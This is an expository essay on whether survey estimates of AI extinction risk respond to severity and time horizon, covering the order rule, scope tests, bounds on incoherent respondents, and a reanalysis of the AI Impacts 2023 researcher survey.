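# Testing whether AI risk estimates respond to severity and time horizon: within-subject and between-subject survey designs

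## What does it mean for a risk estimate to respond to severity and horizon?

Surveys of AI risk ask people how likely it is that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction, or some lesser catastrophe, usually by a stated date. Respondents may be members of the public, AI researchers, or people with a good record of forecasting elections and wars. Many people in the field call this probability p(doom). Estimates vary enormously. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay critical of such figures, lists estimates of 10 to 20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, 0 from the investor Marc Andreessen, and 95% or more from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

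Nobody can yet check AI risk estimates against events, but a survey designer can change the question and see whether the answer changes. The designer can make the outcome worse or change the horizon, which is the date by which, or the period within which, the event must happen. An estimate responds to severity if it falls as the outcome gets worse, and to horizon if it rises as the period gets longer.

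### Nested events and the order rule

Two events are nested when one of them cannot happen without the other. Extinction by 2100 cannot happen without the death of at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, so extinction is the narrower event and the death of at least a tenth is the wider one. The wider event takes in the narrower one and something more:

P(at least a tenth die) = P(extinction) + P(at least a tenth die, but some people survive)

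If one event is nested within another, the narrower event cannot be more likely than the wider one, because the probability that only the wider one happens cannot be negative. This is the order rule. Suppose a respondent gives 3% for extinction by 2100 and 10% for the death of at least a tenth of humanity by then. Her answers imply a 7% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity but leaves survivors. If she had swapped the two numbers, they would imply a probability of minus 7%, which is impossible. A pair of answers from one person that breaks the rule is an order violation.

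Her 10% is an exceedance probability, the probability of harm at or above a stated level. A survey uses a severity ladder when it asks for separate probabilities of increasingly severe outcomes. Outcomes worded with "at least" nest, but bands such as "between a tenth and a half of humanity dies" and "everyone dies" exclude each other, so a person may coherently think either one more likely.

The rule works the same way for time. Extinction by 2050 is also extinction by 2100, provided that nothing else in the question changes. A respondent who gives 2% for 2050 and 5% for 2100 has put 3 percentage points on the years in between. To get from there to the hazard, the probability that the event happens in a period given that it has not happened before, one divides by the probability that humanity is still there in 2050:

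hazard for 2050 to 2100 = (0.05 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02) ≈ 0.031, or about 3.1%

If the survey asks the same person how likely the event is to have happened by each of many dates, her answers form a cumulative probability curve. This curve can only rise or stay level, even though the hazard can rise or fall from one period to the next.

The order rule forbids reversals but permits ties. Someone who answers 5% for both 2050 and 2100 implies that the hazard after 2050 is zero. A person could believe that, perhaps because they think AI systems will either escape human control in the first decades or never do so. Someone who gives 5% to both extinction and the death of a tenth of humanity may think that any AI catastrophe big enough to kill a tenth would go on to kill everyone. Flat answers are equal or nearly equal probabilities from one person for different severities or horizons. They don't break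 the order rule, but they may tell a researcher very little, since a person with no view who wrote the same number twice would produce them too.

### Sensitivity, coherence and accuracy

Three qualities that might make an answer good are easily confused: sensitivity, coherence and accuracy. Answers are sensitive if they change when severity or horizon changes, and insensitive if they change little or not at all, whether the comparison is between groups of people or within one person. One person's probabilities are coherent if, taken together, they obey the rules of probability. Accuracy is how well an answer matches the world.

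Sensitivity, coherence and accuracy are separate properties. A respondent who gives 8% for extinction by 2050 and 5% for extinction by 2100 is sensitive to horizon but incoherent, because the probability cannot fall as the horizon lengthens. Another who gives 40% and 90% is sensitive and coherent but may be far from the true risk. A third who gives 0.1% for both dates is insensitive and coherent, and may be the most accurate of the three.

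Coherence is a weak requirement for a risk estimate. An essay from the Cosmos Institute points out that treating probability as a person's degree of belief requires only that their beliefs be consistent with each other, so a p(doom) of 95% and one of 50% can both pass. The essay treats this as a reason to keep such numbers out of policy, though one can accept the premise without going that far. Failing the test is still informative, because two answers that break the order rule cannot both be right, however AI turns out.

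### Comparing groups and comparing answers

In a between-subject test, the researcher randomly assigns each respondent to a group, and each group sees only one version of the question. One group might read "by 2050" and the other "by 2100". Random assignment means the groups differ only by chance, so if their typical answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference.

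In a within-subject test, the same person answers several versions of a question, and the researcher compares her answers. Only this design can detect an order violation, because a violation is a relation between two answers from the same person. The drawback is that a respondent who sees 2050 and 2100 on the same page can work out what the researcher is looking for, or may notice a consideration she would otherwise have missed.

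### The bird study

The between-subject test came out of a dispute over how much Exxon owed after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989. Governments seemed likely to work out the amount using contingent valuation, a survey method in which economists ask people what they would pay for something that no market sells, such as the survival of a species they will never see. Exxon hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute, a research organisation in North Carolina, and Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) reported the team's findings in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*.

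Their questionnaire described open ponds of waste oil in Texas, Oklahoma and New Mexico, where migrating ducks and geese land and drown. It asked how much, at most, the respondent's household would pay each year in higher prices to cover the ponds with wire nets. Shoppers at two malls in suburban Atlanta each filled in one of three versions, in which the covers would save about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year.

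The mean offers were $80, $78 and $88, from groups of 288, 286 and 281 people. The median offer was $25 in all three groups. The standard deviations were between $132 and $187, so each mean is uncertain by roughly $10 either way. The survey could have missed a real rise of $20 or $30, but not one anywhere near proportional to the number of birds.

In a second experiment, the same team asked some people what they would pay to limit the damage from small oil spills only, and others what they would pay to limit the damage from all spills, including small ones. When respondents could name any sum, the average was higher for small spills alone than for all spills.

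The bird result warrants some caution. Each version of the survey also told respondents what share of the region's 8.5 million waterfowl was at stake, which was "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%". A respondent who cared more about the population than about individual birds might reasonably have considered all three shares small. The sponsor, Exxon, also had an interest in the result. Kevin Boyle, one of the economists, writes in a later foreword that the team chose its questions without pressure or guidance from Exxon. William Desvousges recalls in his preface that he answered a request for proposals in which Exxon listed the research ideas that interested it, and says he had expected the survey to pass.

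The study had consequences for how surveys of this kind are judged. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had asked a panel of experts whether such surveys were reliable enough for damage claims. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) listed "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult" among the faults that would lead the panel to judge a survey's findings unreliable. *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016) still discussed that phrase more than twenty years later. Economists call a check for this responsiveness a scope test. Desvousges describes the panel's requirement as calling for independent samples, which makes it a between-subject test.

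### From dollars to dread

*Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) argues that people who would pay the same to save 2,000 birds as 200,000 are expressing an attitude in dollars rather than stating a price. On this account, the question brings an image to mind, perhaps of one exhausted bird with oil in its feathers, and people's feeling about that image determines the amount. The image is much the same for either number of birds.

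Part of the paper's evidence comes from an earlier study of 37 public issues, in which different people judged the issues on different scales. Ranking the issues by the money people offered gave nearly the same order as ranking them by importance, political support or the satisfaction people expected from contributing (rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.84). This is good evidence that the dollar figures reflect a general liking or concern, but it does not by itself show that quantity has no effect. Quantity had some effect in a study of chlorinated drinking water that the paper also reports, where people offered about four times as much when the risk was 600 times as large.

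Kahneman and colleagues apply the account to probability as well as money. In a well-known experiment, people read about a woman called Linda, whose description fits the stereotype of a feminist but not that of a bank teller. They give a higher probability to "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" than to "Linda is a bank teller". Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so anyone who gives both answers has committed an order violation. On this account, people judged the probability by how closely Linda resembled a mental picture. With a frightening risk, they may instead judge likelihood by affect, a good or bad feeling such as dread.

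The analogous claim about AI is that a person who says "10%" may be reporting how worried she is. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay for policymakers, calls such subjective estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers" and adds that a high p(doom) has become a way to signal commitment to AI safety. Its main objection is that forecasters have neither comparable past events nor a tested theory to work from, which would apply even if their answers were not flat. *Music, pandas, and muggers* (2004) reports experiments in which people who value something by feeling respond to whether it is present but hardly to how much of it there is, while people who calculate respond more evenly to amount. If dread of AI sets the number, and the dread is about as strong whether the question mentions 2050 or 2100, the number should hardly move. This is the reasoning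 behind the proposal to treat a flat answer, one that barely changes with the question, as a sign of worry.

That inference picks out only one of several possible causes of the effect. *When is more better?*, by Hsee, Xiao and Rottenstreich, names two besides feeling: a quantity that is hard to judge on its own, and seeing one option without the other. Both apply to someone who answers a single question about extinction by 2100, and neither requires her to be afraid. She may also be guessing. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) says that experts often guess when evidence is scarce, but allows that their guesses may be the best evidence available. One could even count stability in the estimate's favour. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys of AI researchers says that four differently worded questions about extinction or something close to it drew similar answers, and takes this to show that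 the finding is robust.

Moving from birds to probabilities also changes what a test can count as a mistake. No rule determines how much more a person should pay for 200,000 birds than for 2,000. Economists expect that someone who values birds will not offer less for more of them, but this assumes something about her tastes, and she may have no use for the extra birds. Some economists have proposed a stricter check called the add-up test. Apart from the effect of having less money left, a person's offer for two things together should equal her offer for the first plus her offer for the second once she has the first. Even this test only relates her offers to one another. If she offers $80 for 2,000 birds, it doesn't determine what she should offer for 200,000, and much of the later dispute over scope tests has been about how large a response is adequate.

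Probability does have a rule that holds whatever a person wants or believes, which is that an event is at least as likely to happen by a later date as by an earlier one. Forecasting researchers have used the design of the birds study on probabilities too, for instance by asking one group whether Syria's government would fall within three months and another whether it would fall within six. But the rule doesn't determine how much higher the later estimate should be. A respondent who gives 5% for extinction by 2050 can give anything from 5% to 100% for extinction by 2100 without breaking it. Her answer should depend on how much risk she sees in the fifty years between, and researchers can't tell from the two numbers alone whether she has thought about those years at all.

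## Can two groups give the same answer when no one in them is incoherent?

Suppose a polling firm splits its respondents at random. It asks one half how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100, and the other half how likely AI is to kill at least a tenth of humanity by then. The median answer is 5% in both halves. This doesn't show that any respondent is incoherent, even though the respondents as a whole seem to think extinction is no less likely than a much milder catastrophe. Only answers from the same person can be incoherent with each other, and each person answered only one question. Even someone who would have said 5% to both questions would not have broken the order rule, which permits ties.

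Equal group results therefore don't show that any respondent is incoherent, though they still provide some evidence. Imagine the pair of answers that each respondent would give if the firm could ask her each question on its own. The firm learns how the answers to each question are spread across people (the marginal distributions), but not which answers belong to the same person (the joint distribution). Whether any respondent commits an order violation depends on the joint distribution, and many joint distributions fit the same two marginals.

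### Three panels of five people

Each entry in the three imaginary panels below gives one person's probability, in per cent, for the wider event (at least a tenth of humanity dies) and then for the narrower one (extinction). To remove the effect of chance, we assume that the two halves of the survey reproduce each column exactly.

| | Sensitive panel | Flat panel | Reversed panel |
|---|---|---|---|
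| Ana | 2, then 1 | 1, then 1 | 1, then 2 |
| Ben | 4, then 2 | 2, then 2 | 2, then 5 |
| Chloe | 5, then 5 | 5, then 5 | 5, then 10 |
| Dev | 20, then 10 | 10, then 10 | 10, then 20 |
| Eva | 40, then 20 | 20, then 20 | 20, then 1 |

In the sensitive panel, everyone but Chloe gives extinction half the probability of the wider event, and nobody breaks the order rule. The median is still 5% for both events because it depends only on the middle answer. Comparing the means, 14.2% and 7.6%, would have revealed the difference.

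Nobody in the flat panel responds to severity, so both groups in a survey would give the same five answers, and there are no violations.

In the reversed panel, Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev all give extinction a higher probability than an event that includes it. Only Eva obeys the rule. Yet both groups in the survey would again answer 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20%. Because the data are the same, a researcher cannot use any statistic computed from the two groups to distinguish the flat panel from the reversed one.

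If the answers rotate the other way, Ana goes from 1% to 20%, while Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eva go from 2, 5, 10 and 20% to 1, 2, 5 and 10%. The two groups' answers are still identical, but now four of the five people respond to severity in the right direction and only Ana violates the rule. So identical group answers do not even show that most people are insensitive to severity.

### How few violators could there be?

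Group data can sometimes prove that violations exist. Suppose 30% of the people asked about extinction answer above 10%, but only 22% of those asked about the death of a tenth do. If the groups are large enough to ignore chance, at least 8% of people must be violators, meaning that the two answers they would give break the order rule. The general result is:

smallest share of violators = the largest value, over all thresholds x, of (share above x on the narrower event − share above x on the wider event)

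The formula never gives less than zero, because nobody answers above 100%.

To see why the share cannot be smaller, pick any threshold, say 10%. Some of the people who would answer above 10% on the narrower event would also answer above 10% on the wider one. The rest would give the wider event 10% or less and the narrower event more than 10%, so they are violators. Hence:

share above x on the narrower event ≤ share above x on the wider event + share of violators

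This holds at every threshold, so the share of violators is at least the largest excess. At a single threshold, the step follows from the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, which *Partial Identification of Distributional Parameters in Triangular Systems* (2014) sets out in general form. For example, if 30% of people have one property and 78% have another, at least 8% must have both.

This bound is the best possible, because some pairing of the answers always produces exactly this share of violations. To construct it for two groups of n people each, where k is the largest excess counted in people, we sort each group's answers from lowest to highest. We pair the lowest narrower answer with the wider answer k places above the lowest wider answer, the next lowest with the next, and so on until the wider answers run out. The remaining k narrower answers, which are the highest, go with the k lowest wider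 answers.

Only those last k pairs can be violations. If any other pair were a violation, the narrower answer in some position j would exceed the wider answer in position j + k. With that wider answer as the threshold, at least n − j + 1 narrower answers and at most n − j − k wider ones would lie above it. The excess would be at least k + 1, which contradicts the choice of k as the largest excess.

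The result is a special case of a problem posed by Andrei Kolmogorov, which asks what can be known about the sum of two random quantities when only their separate distributions are known. Here the quantities are a person's narrower answer and the negative of her wider answer, so a violation is a sum above zero. Makarov and Rüschendorf independently published the bounds in 1982, and Volker Strassen had proved a related, very general theorem in 1965. Later writers disagreed about whether the bounds could actually occur or could only be approached. Zhang and Richardson settled the question in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024). Their theorems imply that the smallest share of violators can always occur, whatever the two distributions are.

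By the same theory, if two groups have the same distribution of answers, the share of violators can be as high as 100% minus the share who gave the most popular answer. In the reversed panel, one of the five people gives each answer, so at most four can be violators, and four are. If 30% of respondents in each of two such groups said 5%, and no other answer were as popular, between 0% and 70% of respondents could be violators.

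Medical statisticians face the same difficulty because a trial gives each patient either the drug or the placebo, and nobody observes how that patient would have fared on the other. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) states the bounds for the difference between two quantities, the form that suits both patient outcomes and pairs of survey answers. *What's the Harm?* (2022) points out that a change with no average effect can still leave a sizeable group of people worse off. Those people correspond to the violators in a survey whose group results look equal.

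Economists sometimes avoid this difficulty by assuming monotone treatment response, which means that a programme makes nobody worse off. Researchers have used this assumption to study school lunches and children's health. The equivalent for a survey would be to assume that everyone obeys the order rule. A between-subject test would then reveal more, but it could not test whether respondents are coherent, because the researcher would already have assumed that they are.

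*Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) recounts Fan and Park's result that taking respondents' known characteristics into account can tighten the bounds and never loosens them. Suppose half the respondents are under 45. Among them, the share answering above 10% is ten points higher for extinction than for the death of a tenth, while among older respondents it is ten points lower. The two differences cancel in the pooled data. If the researcher analyzes the age groups separately, at least 10% of the younger half must be violators, which is at least 5% of all respondents.

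The reasoning so far ignores chance. In real samples, the largest excess can easily be above zero even if no one is incoherent, so a researcher has to check that it is larger than chance would produce. The one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way of comparing two distributions, does this.

### Identical distributions, equal means and equal medians

If the two distributions match exactly, either everyone is flat or someone violates the order rule. Identical distributions have the same mean, so each person's wider answer minus her narrower one averages zero across people. If nobody violates the order rule, none of these differences is negative. They can then average zero only if every one is zero, which means everyone is flat.

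This argument uses only the means, so exactly equal means would lead to the same two possibilities. In practice, equal means are much weaker evidence, because no survey can establish exact equality and a few high answers can dominate a mean. Suppose 90% of people would give 1% for the wider event and 0.5% for extinction, and the other 10% would give 50% for both. The means are 5.9% and 5.45%. With 300 people in each group, the gap between the means would typically vary by about 1.2 percentage points from one survey to the next by chance. The researcher would probably report no difference, although nine people in ten would give half as high an answer for extinction. Comparing the whole distributions would reveal the difference, since everyone would answer above 0.5% for the wider event but only a tenth would do so for extinction.

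Equal medians show very little about how individuals would answer. In a panel of 101 people, they guarantee only that at least one person gives extinction a probability as high as, or higher than, that of the wider event. The other hundred may all give extinction the lower probability. Even if the median is higher for extinction, only one person has to give extinction the higher probability. Suppose 51 people would say 6% for extinction and 50 would say 0%, while 51 would say 4% for the death of a tenth of humanity and 50 would say 40%. The medians are 6% for extinction and 4% for the wider event. But if 50 of the people who say 6% for extinction would say 40% for the wider event, only one person in the panel gives extinction the higher probability.

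Readers therefore can't calculate the bound from a survey report that gives only medians. This matters when comparing typical answers to differently worded extinction questions, a comparison that surveys of AI researchers encourage.

### Pairs of answers that nobody gave

In a between-subject test, each person answers only one of the two questions, but the bound treats each person as having an answer to both. Applying the result to people who answer both questions also requires assuming that a person's answer does not depend on which other questions the survey asked.

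That assumption may well be false. Someone who would say 5% to either question alone might lower her figure for extinction once she saw both, and Kahneman and Tversky (1982), in *The study of statistical intuitions*, warned that asking the same person several versions can create the effect the researcher is looking for. If the assumption is false, the bound still holds, but only for the number of people whose answers would conflict if they gave them in separate surveys. Some of those people might give consistent answers when they see both questions together, so a within-subject test that found few violations would not refute the bound.

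It is also debatable whether such people are incoherent. A respondent who would answer 5% or 3% depending on which question she got might hold two conflicting beliefs, or she might have no settled belief and make up a number when asked. The group data fit either explanation.

### Would Assad fall within three months, or six?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner describe a real test of this kind in their book *Superforecasting* (2015). In early 2012, Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria was fighting a rebellion. The government had well-armed supporters and powerful allies in the region, but its soldiers were defecting in large numbers and the fighting had reached the capital. A forecaster might weigh these facts and settle on a 50% chance that the government would fall, without noticing that she had never considered a time frame.

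Daniel Kahneman predicted that most forecasters would do something like this. The researchers asked one random group how likely the regime was to fall in the next three months, and another the same question about the next six. They did this separately with ordinary forecasters and with superforecasters, who came from forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* describes how the research team picked the top performers each year and put them in elite teams.

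Each forecaster answered only one of the two versions. Falling within six months includes falling within any shorter period. The first two columns of figures in the table are the forecasters' answers, and the other two are calculated from them.

| | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | 6-month figure if the hazard stayed constant | Hazard for months 4 to 6 that fits both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
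| Ordinary forecasters | 40% | 41% | 64% | 1.7% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% | 10.6% |

If the hazard is constant, a regime that survives the first three months faces the same risk in the next three. With a 40% risk in each period, it survives both with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so it falls within six months with probability 64%. The ordinary forecasters' 41% is far below that. For 40% and 41% to be consistent, the hazard would have to drop from 40% in the first three months to (0.41 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 1.7%, in the next three.

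The rules of probability allow this. Both groups gave the longer period the higher probability, so their figures don't prove that anyone broke those rules. A constant hazard is only a convenient benchmark, and a forecaster's hazard can reasonably fall over time. Suppose she thinks the regime is 37.5% likely to be brittle and otherwise solid. A brittle regime has a 40% chance of falling in any three months, and a solid one has no chance. Her probabilities are then 15% for three months and 24% for six, the same as the superforecasters'. Her hazard falls because each month that the regime survives is evidence that it is solid. It would therefore be a mistake to mark the superforecasters down for saying 24% rather than the roughly 28% that a constant hazard implies. Tetlock and Gardner themselves call perfect sensitivity to scope tricky to define.

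The same model can produce the ordinary forecasters' figures, but only if the forecaster holds beliefs that are coherent but very specific. The forecaster would have to think the regime is 41% likely to be brittle and, if it is brittle, 97.5% likely to fall within three months.

These calculations treat each group as if it were one person. If 40% and 41% are medians, the forecasters could resemble the sensitive panel, with almost everyone giving the longer period a higher probability. If they are means, the forecasters could resemble that panel less closely, because the average forecaster would add only one percentage point for the extra three months. Unless somebody violates the order rule, at most one person in ten could add ten points or more. Sampling error loosens that limit by an amount that depends on group size.

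### What it takes to call the result an error

The ordinary forecasters' result is a mistake only if we also assume that no sensible forecaster in early 2012 would have thought the Syrian regime 40% likely to fall within three months but, if it survived them, about 98% likely to survive the next three. This assumption seems right, but it is a judgment about how civil wars go. Someone who expected one decisive battle for the capital could reject it without contradicting herself.

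Kahneman and Tversky saw the need for such a premise thirty years earlier. They discuss an experiment in which people watched an interview with a prison guard, who came across as either humane or brutal. The experimenters told half the viewers that his opinions were typical of prison staff and the other half that they were not. The guard influenced viewers' ideas about prison staff almost as much when they had been told he was untypical. Kahneman and Tversky concede that one cannot call any one viewer's judgment wrong. They propose that a comparison between groups reveals an error if most people would find the overall result "untenable".

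That standard depends on what people would accept on reflection. Kahneman and Tversky call a mistake an error of application when someone breaks a rule that she knows and accepts. One of them asked squash players whether the better player should prefer a game to 9 points or to 15, and most said that it made no difference. He then argued that a fluke is less likely in a longer game, and nearly all of them agreed at once that they had been wrong. One could test the Syria forecasts the same way, by showing forecasters 40% and 41% side by side and asking whether they would defend the pair. The premise would have good support if they were uncomfortable with the pair, but not if they explained that everything depended on the spring offensive.

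Several points support Kahneman. He claims that people overlook the time frame, as they do in the flat panel, and this does not require anyone to violate the order rule. The argument about marginal and joint distributions therefore rebuts only the stronger charge of incoherence. He also made his prediction before seeing the data. The superforecasters, who were judging the same war, put the risk for months four to six at about 10%, which makes it less likely that the evidence at the time supported 2%. Polls also often ask people about AI extinction without giving a second date for comparison. If people overlook the date in those conditions, the estimates newspapers report have this defect, even if the same people would have corrected them after seeing two dates together.

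Syria was an unusually extreme example, however. On the other questions in the same line of research, ordinary forecasters did respond to scope, but less than they should have. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, a longtime critic of this school of research, argues in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996) that it judges people against needlessly narrow standards of good reasoning. Judging forecasters against a constant hazard would be a fair example of this. His objection has less force against a standard that allows any reasonable pattern of risk over time, since 40% and 41% still look odd by that standard.

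For AI, the premise that the risk must continue into the later period is harder to defend. Someone who expects superhuman AI by 2035 and thinks it will settle humanity's fate quickly could sensibly give nearly equal probabilities of extinction by 2050 and by 2100. The same answers would be puzzling from someone who does not expect such systems before 2070. A between-subject test pools both kinds of respondents, so if its groups' answers match, it cannot show which kind was responsible.

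## What do the differently worded extinction questions put to AI researchers show?

In January 2024 newspapers reported that AI researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure comes from a survey that included a between-subject test. The research organisation AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part in October 2023. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, and her coauthors published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, first as a preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) and then in a journal (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025).

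At the end of the survey, each respondent got one of three extinction questions, chosen at random. In the general version, respondents estimated how likely "future AI advances" were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second version added "within the next 100 years", and the third named the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

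| Wording | People | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23 points | 5% | 47% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 5% | 41% |
| Through loss of control | 661 | 19.4% | 26 points | 10% | 51% |

On a natural reading, the hundred-year event and the loss-of-control event are both special cases of the general one, so neither should be rated more likely than it. Compared with the average answer to the general question, the average was somewhat lower with the hundred-year limit but higher for loss of control.

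### A hundred years, or ever

The means for the general and hundred-year wordings differ by 1.8 percentage points. The standard error of that difference, which measures how much it would typically vary from one survey to the next by chance, is:

√(23² / 1,321 + 22.2² / 655) ≈ 1.1 points

The 95% interval therefore runs from about −0.3 to 3.9 points. It includes zero, so the means don't establish that respondents were sensitive to the horizon.

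They don't establish insensitivity either, because a sensible respondent might lower her answer only slightly. A respondent who thinks a tenth of the risk lies more than a century away should go from 16.2% to about 14.6%, a fall of 1.6 points. The interval is compatible with up to about a quarter of the risk lying beyond the century, but it rules out the 8-point fall one would expect if researchers placed half the risk there and answered accordingly.

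How much of the risk should lie beyond the century depends on when researchers expect very capable AI. One group of respondents gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would be feasible by 2047. That would put most of the danger well inside the hundred years. But another group, asked when all occupations could be automated, put the 50% date at 2116. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising because the two milestones are so similar. A reader who trusts the later date should expect a much bigger fall between answers to the undated and hundred-year questions than one who trusts the earlier date. Many people who saw the undated question may also have assumed a date such as "this century", in which case they were in effect answering the hundred-year question.

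The last column of the table gives stronger evidence of sensitivity. The share answering 10% or more is about 6 percentage points lower with the hundred-year limit (standard error 2.4). If the limit made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in seventy. This is decent evidence that the limit lowered some people's answers, but it is the most favourable of several comparisons that the data allow.

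The medians don't show these differences clearly because people answer in round numbers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the results, that almost nobody answers 7%. The median therefore stays at 5% when 41% or 47% of people answer 10% or more, and jumps to 10% when 51% do. Mowshowitz estimates that the "real" median for the loss-of-control wording is closer to 8%.

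(The journal version describes the shares in one place as answers above 10% and in another as answers of 10% or higher. It must be the latter. If 51% of people had answered above 10%, the median would have been above 10% as well.)

### The narrower event that came out higher

The mean for loss of control is 3.2 points above the mean for the general wording, with a standard error of 1.2 and a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 5.5. Chance would produce a gap this large, in either direction, in less than one in a hundred surveys. The same two questions were asked of a smaller sample in 2022, where the mean was 20.5% among the 162 people asked about loss of control and 15.7% among the 149 given the general wording. That gap is in the same direction, but the groups were too small to settle anything by themselves.

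At a threshold of 10%, the excess is about 4 points, so the bound from group data implies that at least 4% of respondents would be violators. This estimate is uncertain, because its standard error is 2.4 points and an excess that large would arise by chance about one time in thirty.

The means give a steadier estimate. A group's mean answer equals the share of people who answer above a threshold, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 100%. If two means differ by 3.2 points, these shares also differ by 3.2 points on average, so they must differ by at least that much at some threshold. At least 3% of respondents are therefore violators, or about 1% using the bottom of the interval. The true figure could be many times higher.

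All this assumes that respondents took the loss-of-control event to be the narrower one, and some may not have. The question asked about human inability to control AI "causing" extinction, and a hurried reader could take the inability for granted and estimate how likely extinction would be as a result. That conditional probability can be higher than the overall risk without contradiction. Other readers may have understood "AI advances" to mean the technology acting by itself, excluding people's failure to manage it. A future survey could remove much of the doubt by asking how likely it is both that humans will lose control of AI and that this will cause extinction.

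Mowshowitz suggests two explanations that assume respondents read the question as intended. They may have made the same error people make in the Linda problem, where a more detailed description seems more probable. Or the mention of losing control may have made them think about what could happen, while the general wording did not. If the second explanation is right, the loss-of-control group gave the better-considered answer, and the general answers are too low.

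Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he regretted taking part in the survey because it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. The loss-of-control wording comes closest to specifying one, and it drew the highest answers. Adding a mechanism might therefore raise the estimates, whether or not it improved them.

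### The same people also rated "extremely bad" outcomes

Earlier in the survey, every respondent had answered another question about the effects of advanced AI. It told them to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and asked them to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the results for 2,704 people:

| Impact | Mean | Median |
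|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 9% | 5% |

Respondents could not skip this question, and about 95% of them also answered one of the extinction questions. More than 2,600 people therefore gave two related probabilities each, which allows a within-subject test in addition to the between-subject test of the three extinction wordings.

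The mean probability is 9% for extremely bad outcomes and 16.2% for the general extinction wording. One would expect the first figure to be at least as high as the second, because the survey gives extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome. The 7-point gap is far too large to be chance in samples of this size. Even the hundred-year extinction wording has a mean more than 5 points higher than the mean for extremely bad outcomes.

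Grace and colleagues compare the medians and the shares of people answering 10% or more. They describe the 38% of people who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance as comparable to, though somewhat lower than, the shares for the extinction questions. They think this similarity suggests that people who imagined extremely bad outcomes were mostly thinking of extinction or something like it. That may be right, but it makes the 7-point gap between the means harder to explain.

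Of those who saw the general wording, 47% put extinction at 10% or more. Because the wording was assigned at random, about 38% of the same people had probably put extremely bad outcomes at 10% or more. If so, the bound implies that at least 9% of them put extremely bad outcomes below 10% and then put extinction at 10% or more.

### What the assumption about HLMI does

Such a pair of answers would be an order violation if both questions described the same future, but they don't. The five-outcome question covers only futures in which HLMI exists, while the extinction question covers all futures. Let h be a person's probability that HLMI will ever exist, and b her probability of an extremely bad outcome if it does. Suppose she counts extinction and permanent disempowerment as extremely bad. Then a catastrophe caused by AI can contribute at most b × h in futures with HLMI, and at most 1 − h in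 futures without it:

P(AI causes extinction or disempowerment) ≤ b × h + (1 − h)

A respondent with b = 9% and h = 90% has a limit of 8.1% + 10% = 18.1%, so she can answer 16% to the extinction question and still be coherent. But she must then think that in about eight in ten of the futures where HLMI never arrives, weaker AI destroys humanity first, for instance by helping someone engineer a virus. If she is 99% sure that HLMI will exist, her limit falls to 9.9% and an answer of 16% is incoherent.

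For many people, the assumption should have the opposite effect. Someone who thinks HLMI has an even chance of existing, and that lesser systems pose no threat to the species, should give extinction no more than half the probability she gave extremely bad outcomes. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he declined to take part, partly because not every researcher accepts that such machines will be built. Respondents who share his doubts have the most reason to give a lower answer to the extinction question, but answers to that question were higher on average.

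A precise check would need each person's h, which the survey did not collect. The timeline questions are a poor substitute because respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption, which excludes a catastrophe that prevents HLMI from being built.

Two other features of the survey may explain part of the gap. The extinction wordings include disempowerment, and a respondent who expects machines to run the world and treat people kindly might call that "on balance bad". AI Impacts acknowledges that it isn't clear which outcomes respondents had in mind, and that some wrote in risks other than extinction. The extinction question also came last, so some people may have become more worried as they worked through the survey.

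Nobody seems to have published the person-by-person comparison. Grace and colleagues compare only group summaries. The anonymised answers are public, and data cleaning should not have removed the relevant cases. The team excluded only two extinction answers, both outside the 0–100% range, whereas it excluded timeline answers from 206 people who gave lower probabilities for later years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 data, but its subject is when AI will reach various milestones. The code is available for others to use, according to the post announcing the report, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Counting how many people gave extinction the higher number would take little work. For the reasons above, the count would not prove how many of them were incoherent, but it would show whether the 7-point gap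 comes from a few people with very large differences between their answers or from many with small ones.

### Robust, or insensitive?

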